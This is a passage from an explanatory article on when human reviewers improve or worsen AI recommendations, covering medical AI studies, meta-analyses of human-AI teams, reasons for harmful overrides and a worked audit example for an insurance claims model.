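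If every difference was an override, 71 overrides were harmful and 40 were helpful. Doctors would have been right 36% of the time, well below the 50% needed to avoid making the AI's advice worse overall. The net loss would be 31 of 461 visits, or about 7%. The result is similar when smaller differences in quality are included. According to Epocrates, a medical reference service, the AI's recommendations were better in 20.8% of visits and the doctor's in 11.3%, with no difference in the rest.

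But nobody knows how many of these differences were overrides. ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai study finds AI tool could improve care* quotes Caroline Goldzweig, one of the study's senior authors, who calls it a "major uncertainty" whether doctors scrolled down far enough to see the AI's suggestions. If they didn't, they couldn't have rejected the suggestions, and the study compares the AI with unaided doctors. The solution may then be to make the advice easier to see.

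The ratings could also be biased toward the AI. The doctors who gave them knew which advice came from the AI, and eight of the study's authors worked for K Health, the company that makes it. More than half of the 199 visits needed a third rater because the first two disagreed widely, even though most of the complaints were simple, such as coughs and urinary symptoms.

Shahriar also points out that the study excluded 133 visits, 21% of those with complete records, because the AI had too little confidence to make recommendations. Withholding recommendations when confidence is low is sensible, but the results therefore don't cover cases that are hard for the AI. The radiology results suggest that doctors should rely more on their own judgment in those cases.

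### The argument for removing the doctor

In August 2026, the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel with Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: questioning patients, diagnosing them, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. They write that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who tries to correct its errors will probably make its work worse.

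*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 cases they reviewed. It also describes a trial in which diabetes patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

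These results show that AI can outperform doctors, but not that doctors make its output worse when they review it. A doctor who is less accurate than an AI can still improve its output by overriding it only with good reason, so the claim that overrides do harm depends on evidence that doctors choose badly when they override.

Emanuel and colleagues cite two reviews in support. In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields, adding people to an AI that outperformed them lowered performance on average. According to the essay, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of doctors and AI did not outperform AI alone.

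The second review appears to be a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues, which *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* also describes. By that account, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician-AI teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Considering the AI's output alongside one's own assessment also worked better than passing the case from one to the other. The meta-analysis therefore gives good reason to doubt that a doctor's review improves a strong AI's output. It is weaker evidence that such review does harm, because a team that fails to beat the AI may still match it.

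The essay also predicts that doctors will lose skill as they rely on AI more, as has already happened to some doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI help. If so, doctors would get worse at catching the AI's errors while the AI made fewer of them, and both changes would weaken the case for routine review.

Some of the authors could profit if regulators accept their argument. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. A hostile reply in The Medical Republic, *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, adds that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with healthcare holdings. These interests are a good reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't make the argument wrong. Doctors' organizations also have a stake in the outcome.

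### Replies to the essay

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) quotes John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, as saying that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asking whether anyone with chest pain would want an AI to treat them in the emergency room. Patients' preferences matter, but Whyte's question doesn't address the essay's claim about accuracy.

In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, part of an exchange with Emanuel and Baker-Butler, the physician Robert Wachter (2026) agrees that AI will often outperform doctors when someone has already selected the relevant facts, and that doctors may then hinder it. But real patients often don't know which facts matter. Wachter cites Bean's 2026 Oxford study, in which AI diagnosed much less accurately when laypeople described the case than when it received a prepared summary.

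Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the laypeople in that study were describing someone else's symptoms. In one case, the patient had the worst headache of their life, but the participant typed "bad headache." A real patient would be less likely to make that mistake. They add that expert physicians judged Google's AMIE system better than human doctors at questioning patients, rating it favorably 97% of the time for drawing out the patient's complaints, compared with 50% for the doctors.

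However, the patients in the AMIE study were actors, and an actor who has learned a case may describe it more clearly than a frightened or confused patient would. Emanuel and Baker-Butler's best evidence from real patients is the Cedars-Sinai study, which shows that an AI can collect enough information from them to advise well on simple complaints. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also treat the study as proof that doctors made worse recommendations even with the AI's advice available. But nobody knows how many doctors read that advice, so the study can't show that the doctors' review made the AI's advice worse.

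Wachter also compares doctors to doormen. Owners who replace their building's doorman with an automatic door may learn too late how much else the doorman did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman doesn't cause deaths, whereas doctors misdiagnose about 12 million cases a year. Their reply is fair if doctors can still do their other work after an AI takes over diagnosis, for instance explaining the diagnosis to patients and discussing it with them.

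Another objection is that better answers don't always make patients healthier. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* cites a randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, where an AI assistant improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. This is a good reason not to judge AI by paperwork or test scores. However, the trial tested clinicians using an AI assistant, so it doesn't show how an AI would do alone. Emanuel and colleagues could argue that the clinicians didn't follow some of the assistant's good advice.

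Ranji is right that there is little evidence from real care. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* notes that most comparisons of doctors and AI on clinical reasoning use simulated cases. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from combining people and AI. But the studies usually measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes, and they defined success inconsistently.

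Doctors can also improve an AI's answers without overriding them. *Human-AI collaboration lifts diagnostic decisions* describes a 2025 study by Lam and colleagues, who gave five AI models 35 cases from Massachusetts General Hospital. The models ranked the correct diagnosis first more often when the researchers gave them several doctors' combined lists of possible diagnoses. A single doctor's list sometimes helped and sometimes made the answer worse.

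Here the doctors supply ideas and the model makes the final choice, which reverses the usual roles. Combining several doctors' lists probably works better than using one because doctors make different mistakes, while a single doctor's list may lead the model toward that doctor's error. The results are evidence for using what doctors know, but not for letting one doctor override the AI's answer.

### When doctors accept wrong advice

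Preventing bad overrides would not stop doctors from accepting AI errors they should have overridden. The trial by Everett and colleagues points to this danger. In 12 cases, or 8% of those in which doctors answered before seeing the AI's analysis, they changed their answer to a worse one after seeing it. An average gain doesn't help a patient whose doctor abandons the right diagnosis, though most of the 12 answers lost only one point out of four and far more cases improved.

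Some of the AI's mistakes are easy to catch. In the same trial, the AI stated that a patient had a fever when the recorded temperature was 99.6°F, below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. One doctor corrected this error, which doctors could check against the temperature in the case description. A plausible but wrong diagnosis is much harder to spot, because the doctor needs enough independent knowledge to recognize that another diagnosis fits better.

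Asking the AI to explain its recommendations may not solve the problem. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) describes a review of 45 studies. The review found that explanations could increase clinicians' trust in AI but could also lead them to trust wrong recommendations. Experienced clinicians sometimes gained less from AI than less experienced ones, although the studies had conflicting results on this.

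Choosing when to show doctors the AI's answer involves a similar trade-off. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than doctors who saw it second. Everett and colleagues suspect that an answer is more persuasive before the doctor has formed a view. If the AI is usually right, being persuaded by it raises the average score but also makes the AI's errors harder to catch.

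Missed overrides are also easy to overlook in research. In the Cedars-Sinai study, the raters examined all 199 visits in which the doctor and the AI differed but only 85 of the 262 in which they agreed. If both had recommended the wrong treatment in one of the other 177 visits, the raters would not have found the error. A hospital that reviews only disagreements will also miss errors that the doctor and the AI share, and it will miss more of them as its doctors come to trust the AI.

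### Departures from guidelines and treatment advice

A doctor can accept an AI's diagnosis and still have good reason to reject the treatment it recommends. A patient may prefer living with mild symptoms to risking surgery, or may be unable to take a drug four times a day.

Parsons warned in 2024 that doctors had reduced the AI's accuracy. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports that Parsons and Adam Rodman believe AI increasingly matches or surpasses doctors at diagnosis, but that doctors must remain accountable for treatment decisions because someone has to weigh the patient's circumstances and accept the risk.

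This is a good reason to keep a doctor responsible for treatment, but it doesn't make every departure from standard advice a good one. Emanuel and Baker-Butler point to the Beers Criteria, a list of drugs that are inappropriate for older people because of side effects. In studies, 15% to 35% of older people living outside institutions had prescriptions for drugs on the list. Some of those prescriptions may be justified. But in the alert studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged only 14% to 57% of doctors' overrides appropriate when the alert was about an older patient.

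Being accountable for a patient's treatment doesn't make a doctor better at diagnosis. An accountable doctor can still replace a correct AI diagnosis with a wrong one and then carefully treat the wrong disease. Hospitals should ask doctors to record disagreements with the AI's diagnosis separately from disagreements with its treatment advice. Experts can later check a disputed diagnosis against test results, but judging a disputed treatment also requires knowing what the patient wanted.

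## Finding out why people override wrongly

Records from courts and lenders give some clues to why people override wrongly. For example, some judges grew stricter after a shocking case, and loan officers did worse when they were tired or behind on their targets. But such records rarely show what a person knew or was thinking. Experiments give clearer evidence because researchers can control the information people have, the quality of the advice and the rewards.

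The remedy depends on why people override wrongly. Someone who distrusts the model after seeing it fail needs different help from someone who is trying to impress a manager.

### What 106 experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone, and people did with the AI. Emanuel and colleagues cited this meta-analysis in their argument for autonomous medical AI.

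The experiments scored performance in different ways, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted the results to Hedges' *g*. Hedges' *g* is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary, with a correction for small samples. If the standard deviation on a test is 10 points, a *g* of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than people without AI (*g* = 0.64). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger than the people (*g* = −0.54), and better than either alone when the people were stronger (*g* = 0.46).

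In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Anyone who saw the AI's answer could have matched its performance by always accepting it. So where the AI was stronger than people, the two together did worse than the AI alone mostly because harmful overrides outweighed helpful ones.

Two of the tasks show the contrast well because they used the same interface and pool of participants, and the AI was equally accurate in both.

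| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. These results fit that explanation, since people who are right 55% of the time about whether a review is fake do barely better than guessing and are unlikely to recognize the AI's errors.

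The average poorly predicts what will happen in any one workplace, because results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed set of answers. For open-ended work such as writing, the combination did slightly better than either alone (0.19), but there was too little data to rule out the possibility of no effect.

### Did the participants have a chance to learn?

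Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments make people look worse than they need to be. They re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no *outcome feedback* (participants were never told the right answers). Only 10 of the papers included a condition with such feedback.

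The table gives their estimates of *g*, again comparing people working with AI to the better of the two alone. The ranges are 95% credible intervals, which show how uncertain each estimate is.

| | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Experiments in which the AI explained its answers | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

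The evidence that feedback helps is suggestive but not strong. Both estimates with feedback are compatible with no gain, and the 0.30 rests on only 24 of the 370 results. None of the studies randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have had better results for another reason. Berger and colleagues checked the other study characteristics one at a time and found the same direction each time, but they agree that only new experiments can settle the question. The firmest result in the table is that people who got explanations without feedback did worse than the better of human or AI alone.

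Many real reviewers, such as bail judges and lenders, don't get full feedback either, so the experiments with discouraging results may be the realistic ones for them. But feedback doesn't guarantee good overrides. Demand planners see sales figures every month and still make many harmful adjustments.

People who lack feedback on their overrides can also appear prejudiced against machines. Francis de Véricourt and Huseyin Gurkan argue that people may keep overriding a better machine because their working conditions prevent them from learning that it is better (described in ESMT Berlin, 2023). If so, showing them how their past overrides turned out would do more good than telling them to trust the machine.

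### New information and its misuse

When people see AI advice, they may learn something new, but they may also use it badly. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate these two effects:

improvement from AI advice = value of the new information − cost of misusing it

The improvement from advice is the fall in a person's average error compared with working alone. It equals the value of the new information minus the loss from misuse. The value is how much a perfect reasoner with the same knowledge would gain from the advice, which can't be negative because a perfect reasoner could ignore the advice. The loss depends on how far the person's decisions are from the perfect reasoner's. If the loss is larger than the value, the person would have done better without the advice. This equation holds exactly for squared error and some other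 measures of error.

An accurate AI may offer an expert little new information. If a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray, much of the AI's advice will repeat what the radiologist has already seen. The radiologist may mistakenly treat that advice as independent evidence, even though it rests on the same facts as their own judgment. This error is called *correlation neglect*.

Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. A flag from one of them raises the chance of disease to 6.5%. If the doctor and the AI use independent evidence, flags from both raise it to 83.1%.

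But if both flagged the patient because of the same shadow on the same X-ray, the second flag adds no information and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent confirmation will put it at 83%.

In that example the doctor accepts a wrong recommendation, but counting a fact twice can also cause a harmful override. Suppose a lender should refuse any loan with more than a 20% chance of default. The model puts an applicant's chance at 15%, which already reflects a missed payment. The loan officer notices the missed payment and knows that such payments are twice as common among people who default. Doubling the odds raises the officer's estimate to 26%, so the officer wrongly overrides the model's approval.

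The damage depends on the *overlap*, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. In the model Amin and colleagues use, people who double-count still benefit from the advice if the overlap is below one half. Above that, advice from a weak AI makes them do worse than they would alone.

If the overlap is two-thirds and the person's own information is as precise as the general knowledge they started with, the advice does harm until the AI's information is about two-thirds as precise as the person's. The person with AI does best from that point until the AI's information is about 1.1 times as precise as the person's. After that, the AI does better alone. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the range in which a person with this habit improves on a strong AI can be narrow.

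The model assumes that people don't learn to stop double-counting. It also covers only one kind of misuse. The radiologists who gave the AI's predictions too little weight misused them in a different way, which the general equation would also count as a loss.

An organization can look for double-counting by comparing the reasons people gave for their overrides with the list of facts the model uses. Spanish loan officers, for example, cited good credit histories, which their model probably already used. If overrides based on facts the model uses succeed less often than those based on information it lacks, double-counting is a likely cause.

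### Algorithm aversion after a visible error

In the classic experiments on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it still predicted better than the human alternative. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports that people who had not seen how the algorithm performed were either indifferent to its advice or preferred it. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that people forgive other people's mistakes more readily than an algorithm's.

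Feedback could teach people how good an AI is, but it also shows them the AI's mistakes, which complicates the case for giving feedback. Dietvorst and colleagues (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An employer may therefore have to accept some harmful overrides to get people to use the model at all.

People sometimes prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's. Sele and Chugunova let participants choose between advice from a statistical model and advice from another person, and told them the two were equally accurate. When participants had to accept the advice as given, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the advice raised that share by seven percentage points.

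People who ignore a model are not always averse to it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random for each applicant. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Showing officers the more favorable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission.

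The officers may have had better information, such as essays and recommendation letters. When two equally good models disagree this often about the same applicant, it is sensible to give little weight to either.

If an override log shows a sudden rise in overrides just after the person has seen the model fail, that is a sign of aversion to the model, especially if the rise extends to unrelated cases. But errors sometimes come in runs, for instance when a data feed breaks, and more overrides are then warranted. Checking whether the extra overrides were right helps distinguish the two cases.

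### Rejecting accusations

People may also reject a recommendation because they dislike what it implies about someone. In the lie-detection experiment reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, 373 people each judged ten statements about events such as car accidents and missed deadlines. They also saw verdicts from a supposed AI, which the researchers had made up to be right 89% of the time for one group and 54% for the other. Participants' answers and the AI verdicts used the same 100-point scale, from a confident "lie" to a confident "truth."

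Participants moved the more accurate AI's "lie" verdicts an average of 17 points toward "truth," but moved its "truthful" verdicts only about 3 points toward "lie." The first section's figures for this experiment measure ranking, not the share of right answers. Given one true statement and one lie, the AI rated the true one as more truthful 90% of the time, compared with 76% for participants.

The researchers also concluded that people rejected the AI's most confident verdicts most strongly, but this finding is less secure because a verdict near the end of the scale leaves more room to move back toward the middle. Even people who ignored the AI would appear to reject its confident verdicts most. When the researchers looked only at the size of the changes, participants with the accurate AI changed its confident verdicts no more than its uncertain ones.

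Participants may have been reluctant to accept accusations because people usually assume that others are honest, and because calling someone a liar has negative social consequences. Assuming honesty works well in daily life, where lies are uncommon, but half the statements in the experiment were lies. Overconfidence probably played a part too, since participants who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies tended to depart further from its verdicts.

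An organization can look for this pattern in a log by comparing how often people override harsh and lenient recommendations that the model made with equal confidence. A difference isn't always a mistake, since a fraud investigator may rightly want more certainty before accusing a customer than before clearing one. But it is a problem if the investigator adds caution that the organization has already built into the model's threshold.

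### Missing the model's worst errors

Organizations often keep a reviewer to catch the model's occasional terrible mistake. Sele and Chugunova tested whether people can catch such mistakes. They asked 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked on a math test. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as family background and favorite subject, along with a recommended prediction. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

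The adjustments made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. Participants adjusted only 60% of the recommendations that were off by at least 26 points, compared with 64% of those with smaller errors. They also made smaller changes to the worst recommendations when they adjusted them. Yet participants who could make adjustments were more confident in their predictions than those who couldn't.

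The model is furthest off when a student does much better or worse than their profile suggests. The participants had only the same profile, so it isn't surprising that they failed to find the worst errors. The experiment is good evidence that a reviewer without private information is bad at catching such errors, but much weaker evidence about a reviewer who can interview the student. Participants also received no feedback, so they couldn't learn that their adjustments were doing harm.

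The way a system presents its recommendation may make errors harder to notice. Prison staff in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are right. Staff see the prediction first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They never have to record their own judgment, which may encourage them to agree.

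Reviewers may also stop paying attention when an AI is usually right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this effect. Dell'Acqua concludes that a weaker AI may sometimes produce better joint results. Before choosing a weaker AI for that reason, an employer should check that recruiters using it do better than the stronger AI alone.

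If reviewers are catching the worst errors, their override rate should rise with the size of the model's error. When outcomes aren't known until later, the model's confidence is a rough substitute for error size. Reviewers who override high-confidence and low-confidence recommendations equally often are probably not choosing their overrides well, unless they have information the model lacks that is unrelated to its uncertainty.

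### Explanations that don't improve overrides

Showing people why a model made its recommendation has been a disappointing remedy. Vaccaro and colleagues found that explanations made no significant difference on average. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have often failed to help people rely on AI when it is right and override it when it is wrong, and that many studies found they made people worse at this. Explanations can also make people more confident in their decisions without improving them.

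A common kind of explanation lists the facts that counted most in the recommendation. This gives a reviewer something to disagree with, but often no way to check whether the recommendation is right. Suppose a loan officer sees that a recent change of address counted heavily against an applicant, finds this silly, and approves the loan. A change of address may still predict default, even if the officer can't think of a reason.

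Explanations increase the damage if they lead people to override more often but no more accurately. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and people override 10% of its recommendations at random. In 1,000 cases, they make 80 harmful overrides and 20 helpful ones, a net loss of 60 correct decisions. If explanations prompt them to override 20% at random, the loss doubles to 120.

Explanations can also reduce overrides, as they did in the used-car experiment. Fewer overrides raised accuracy because the AI was usually right, but they could have lowered it if the AI had usually been wrong.

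Some explanations give people something to check, such as the AI's mistaken claim that a patient had a fever. To find out whether its explanations help, an organization can show them for a random half of cases. If the override rate changes but people become no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones, the explanations are only changing how much people trust the model.

### Managers, blame and reputation

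People sometimes override wrongly, or fail to override, because of how others will judge them. Workplace Journal's *Research shows workers punished for ignoring AI recommendations even when correct* (2025) describes a laboratory experiment by Mirko Kremer, Francis de Véricourt and Hossein Nikpayam. Participants playing workers decided whether to follow an AI's recommendation, and others playing managers set their bonuses. Managers paid less to workers who departed from the AI's advice, even when the workers' judgment led to better results.

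A press release on ResponseSource adds that this made workers follow the AI out of fear, even when they knew better. Neither account gives the size of the penalty, so it is hard to know how much this would matter in a real job.

Even a modest penalty can suppress good overrides. Suppose a worker earns a $100 bonus for a correct yes/no decision and loses $20 for any override, whatever the result. A worker who is 55% sure that the recommendation is wrong can expect $35 from overriding it ($55 minus $20) and $45 from accepting it. The worker earns more by overriding only when more than 60% sure, so the company loses the benefit of overrides that workers would have made when they were 50% to 60% sure.

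This can make the worker's record look better. The worker still makes the overrides they are surest about, so a larger share of their overrides will be right, but they also miss more overrides they should have made. A manager who looks only at the success rate of overrides might conclude that the penalty is working. Someone will find the missed overrides only by also checking recommendations that the worker accepted.

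A recommendation can discourage overrides even without an explicit penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model it as a default that leaves people worse off if they depart from it, as when a doctor fears the consequences of ignoring a recommended procedure. The Kentucky judges may have responded to a similar pressure when a recommendation let them share the blame.

People may also override too often because they are concerned about their reputations. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who have both their own information and an algorithm's prediction. Highly skilled workers have better information than the algorithm and should sometimes override it, while less skilled workers have worse information and should always follow it. But if only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, overriding would make a worker look skilled, so less skilled workers would start doing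 it too.

This result is theoretical, but an organization could look for the pattern in its own records. If workers override more when their manager can see the model's recommendation, and most of the extra overrides are wrong, they may be trying to look skilled. If they override less when the manager can see it, and a check of accepted cases finds more missed errors, they are more likely to be afraid of blame.

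## Auditing override quality step by step

An audit compares a sample of a team's decisions with independent evidence of what was right. It can show whether reviewers improve on the model, and which overrides do the most good or harm.

Suppose a home insurer uses a model that recommends whether to pay each claim, refuse it or ask the customer for more evidence. Twelve reviewers make the final decisions. In three months they handle 10,000 claims and override the model on 1,000 of them. The insurer wants to know whether it would have done better without those overrides.

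### Record what the reviewer saw and did

A useful log links what the reviewer saw, what they did about it and what happened afterward. Kirchhoff, Berns and colleagues (2026), in *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement*, propose this as the minimum for auditing AI in hospitals. The insurer's log might contain this entry for one claim:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
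| Recommendation, confidence and model version | Refuse, 83%, version 4.2 |
| When the reviewer opened it, and for how long | 10:42, for 95 seconds |
| Reviewer's judgment before seeing it | Pay |
| Final decision | Pay |
| Reason | New fact: a plumber's report dates the leak to before the policy lapsed |
| Later outcome | No dispute after six months |

The opening time matters because a reviewer who never read the recommendation did not really override it. The Cedars-Sinai study could not rule out this possibility. The insurer should also take the final decision from its payment records rather than from the button the reviewer pressed, because the two may differ, as they did with the drug alerts in Seoul.

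Asking for a first judgment on every claim would slow the team down, so the insurer could instead hide the recommendation on a random one claim in 20 until the reviewer has entered a decision. If the reviewer then accepts a wrong recommendation, the first decision shows whether they had failed to spot the error or had given up a correct answer. *Beyond Time Saved* similarly suggests that doctors who use AI to write their notes write a short version of their own for about one note in 20 before reading the AI's.

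### State the goal before seeing the results

Whether an override helped can depend on the goal used to judge it, so a team that picks its goal after seeing the results can pick the one that makes its reviewers, or its model, look best.

The insurer decides to score each decision on whether it was correct under the policy's terms, and to count all errors equally. If it thought wrongly refusing a customer was three times as bad as wrongly paying one, it would need to set that weight now.

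### Choose a yardstick

| Yardstick | When it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Observed outcomes | The outcome appears whatever the person decides | The decision often hides or changes the outcome |
| Near-random assignment of cases | Many reviewers see similar cases but decide differently | It takes a great many cases |
| Randomized trial | The stakes are low enough to let chance decide | It may be unethical |
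| Blind adjudication | Experts can work out the right answer from the file | The experts may be wrong |

Observed outcomes are the best choice for something like sales, where a company can calculate forecast value added. When outcomes are missing but cases reach reviewers almost at random, a same-rate comparison like the one for bail judges can work.

Randomized trials come in two forms. One randomizes whether people see the recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a bail trial in Dane County that did this with little effort. Court staff calculated the risk score for every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The numbers were sequential and only the clerk knew them in advance, so prosecutors couldn't steer cases into either group. This design measures whether showing the recommendation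 helps, but it doesn't directly measure whether the overrides help.

To test that, an organization can randomly select a small share of overrides and carry out the model's recommendation instead. If the insurer did this for 100 of its 1,000 overrides, it could compare the outcomes of those 100 claims with those of the other 900. With only 100 claims in the smaller group, the measured difference would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

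The ethical difficulty is that the organization would knowingly act against the judgment of the person responsible for the case. That may be acceptable when the decision is how much stock to order or which routine complaint to answer first, but it would be wrong to give a patient a drug that the doctor expects to cause harm. Exempting serious cases makes a trial safer, but its results then apply only to minor ones. Reviewers should also know about the trial, and knowing may change how they override.

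The insurer chooses blind adjudication. Many customers whose claims it refuses never appeal, so it can't rely on outcomes, and a trial would mean refusing some claims that its reviewers believe are valid.

### How to adjudicate blind

In blind adjudication, experts judge which answer was right without knowing which one came from the model. The insurer asks two experienced assessors from another office to do this. Each gets the file as it stood on the day of the decision, including anything the reviewer learned by phone. They don't see what happened later, because an assessor who knows that a customer confessed to fraud will find the warning signs obvious.

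Two assessors each decide the claim alone before seeing either answer. They then see the model's answer and the reviewer's in random order and rate each as acceptable or not. A third assessor settles disagreements. The insurer reports how often the first two agreed, since frequent disagreement means the right answer was often unclear.

Removing the model's name may not hide which answer came from it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a Google system that interviews patients and drafts notes for a doctor to approve. The system's notes were significantly wordier than those of the human comparison groups. Someone should therefore put both answers into the same short format. To check whether this worked, the insurer can ask the assessors to guess which answer is the model's. If they do much better than chance, they may be judging the source as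 well as the answer.

Expert time is expensive, so a team might want a language model to adjudicate some cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) recommends that anyone who deploys such a judge keep audit logs, track versions and revalidate it periodically. The insurer could first have the judge score claims that the assessors have already scored, then use it alone only for types of claim where its scores nearly always match theirs. The judge shouldn't be the model that made the recommendations or a closely related one, because it would probably repeat that model's mistakes and mark good overrides as harmful.

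### Neutral overrides and edits to text

Some overrides make no difference to accuracy. At the insurer, an override is neutral if the assessors find both answers acceptable or both wrong. Both are wrong if, for example, the model recommends refusing a valid claim and the reviewer instead asks for evidence the customer has already sent.

Neutral overrides are especially common when people edit text. In the test of Google's system, doctors often edited the AI's notes, in many cases to shorten them. An independent panel compared the edited and unedited versions and found no statistically significant improvement in measures such as the appropriateness of diagnoses and treatment plans. But the doctors consistently corrected the AI's false statements, and an average over many edits can hide a few that matter a great deal.

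Counting changed words doesn't identify the edits that matter. In a 2026 talk, Jinoos Yazdany, who directs AI monitoring at the University of California, San Francisco, described a patient who had to stop taking the drug tacrolimus because of serious side effects. The AI's draft of the note read "Continue tacrolimus." Correcting that error takes one word, while harmless style edits can affect every line. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* similarly criticizes studies that give each note a single similarity score, because the score doesn't show what content changed.

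*Actionable Feedback* (2026) offers a better way to sort edits. It compares AI-written and doctor-written summaries of hospital stays detail by detail. Its rules separate differences in wording from those in content, such as a missing dose, a diagnosis stated with too much certainty or a direct contradiction. An auditor can count wording changes as neutral and send the rest to adjudicators. But the rules treat the doctor's version as correct wherever the two conflict. An auditor can't assume that, because the audit is meant to check whether the doctor was correct.

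### Check accepted recommendations too

McCoy, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Clinical Decision Support Alert Appropriateness*, noted that most studies of medical alerts evaluated only whether overrides were justified, which leaves out alerts that clinicians followed but should have overridden.

The insurer randomly samples 400 of the 1,000 overridden claims and 600 of the 9,000 accepted ones, then mixes them together. It adds a plausible alternative as the second answer for each accepted claim. Otherwise the assessors could identify the overridden claims because only those would have two answers.

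To find more missed overrides for the same effort, the insurer can sample more heavily from accepted recommendations in which the model had low confidence. It must then give those claims less weight when it estimates the overall error rate.

### From scores to a verdict

The assessors find 140 of the 400 overrides helpful, 200 harmful and 60 neutral. The last column of the table shows helpful overrides minus harmful ones, per 100 overrides.

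| Reviewer's reason | Overrides | Helpful | Harmful | Neutral | Net per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New fact the model lacked | 120 | 78 | 30 | 12 | +40 |
| Model misread the file | 160 | 44 | 92 | 24 | −30 |
| "Unusual claim" | 120 | 18 | 78 | 24 | −50 |
| All | 400 | 140 | 200 | 60 | −15 |

The overrides lose 15 correct decisions per 100, or about 150 across all 1,000 overrides. Since the reviewers override 10% of claims, this lowers overall accuracy by 1.5 percentage points.

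The assessors also find errors in 24 of the 600 accepted recommendations, or 4%, which suggests about 360 missed overrides among the 9,000 accepted claims. The insurer can now estimate how accurate the model would have been alone:

- Of the accepted recommendations, 96% were right, which is 8,640 claims.
- Of the overridden ones, the model was right in the 500 harmful cases. It was also right in 90 neutral ones, assuming that the assessors accepted both answers in 36 of the 60 neutral overrides they scored.
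- The model was therefore right on 9,230 of 10,000 claims, or 92.3%. After the reviewers' overrides, accuracy was 90.8%.

The model made 770 errors. The reviewers fixed 350, accepted 360, and replaced the other 60 with different wrong answers. If the insurer had looked only at the overrides, it would have known that the reviewers were too quick to reject good recommendations, but not that they accepted nearly half of the bad ones.

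The breakdown by reason suggests that the harm came from overrides based on rereading the same file. Overrides based on a new fact improved decisions. With only the new-fact overrides in effect, accuracy would have been about 93.5%, higher than the model's or the team's. The insurer shouldn't count on the whole gain, because if reviewers learn that citing a new fact gets their overrides approved, they will start citing one more often.

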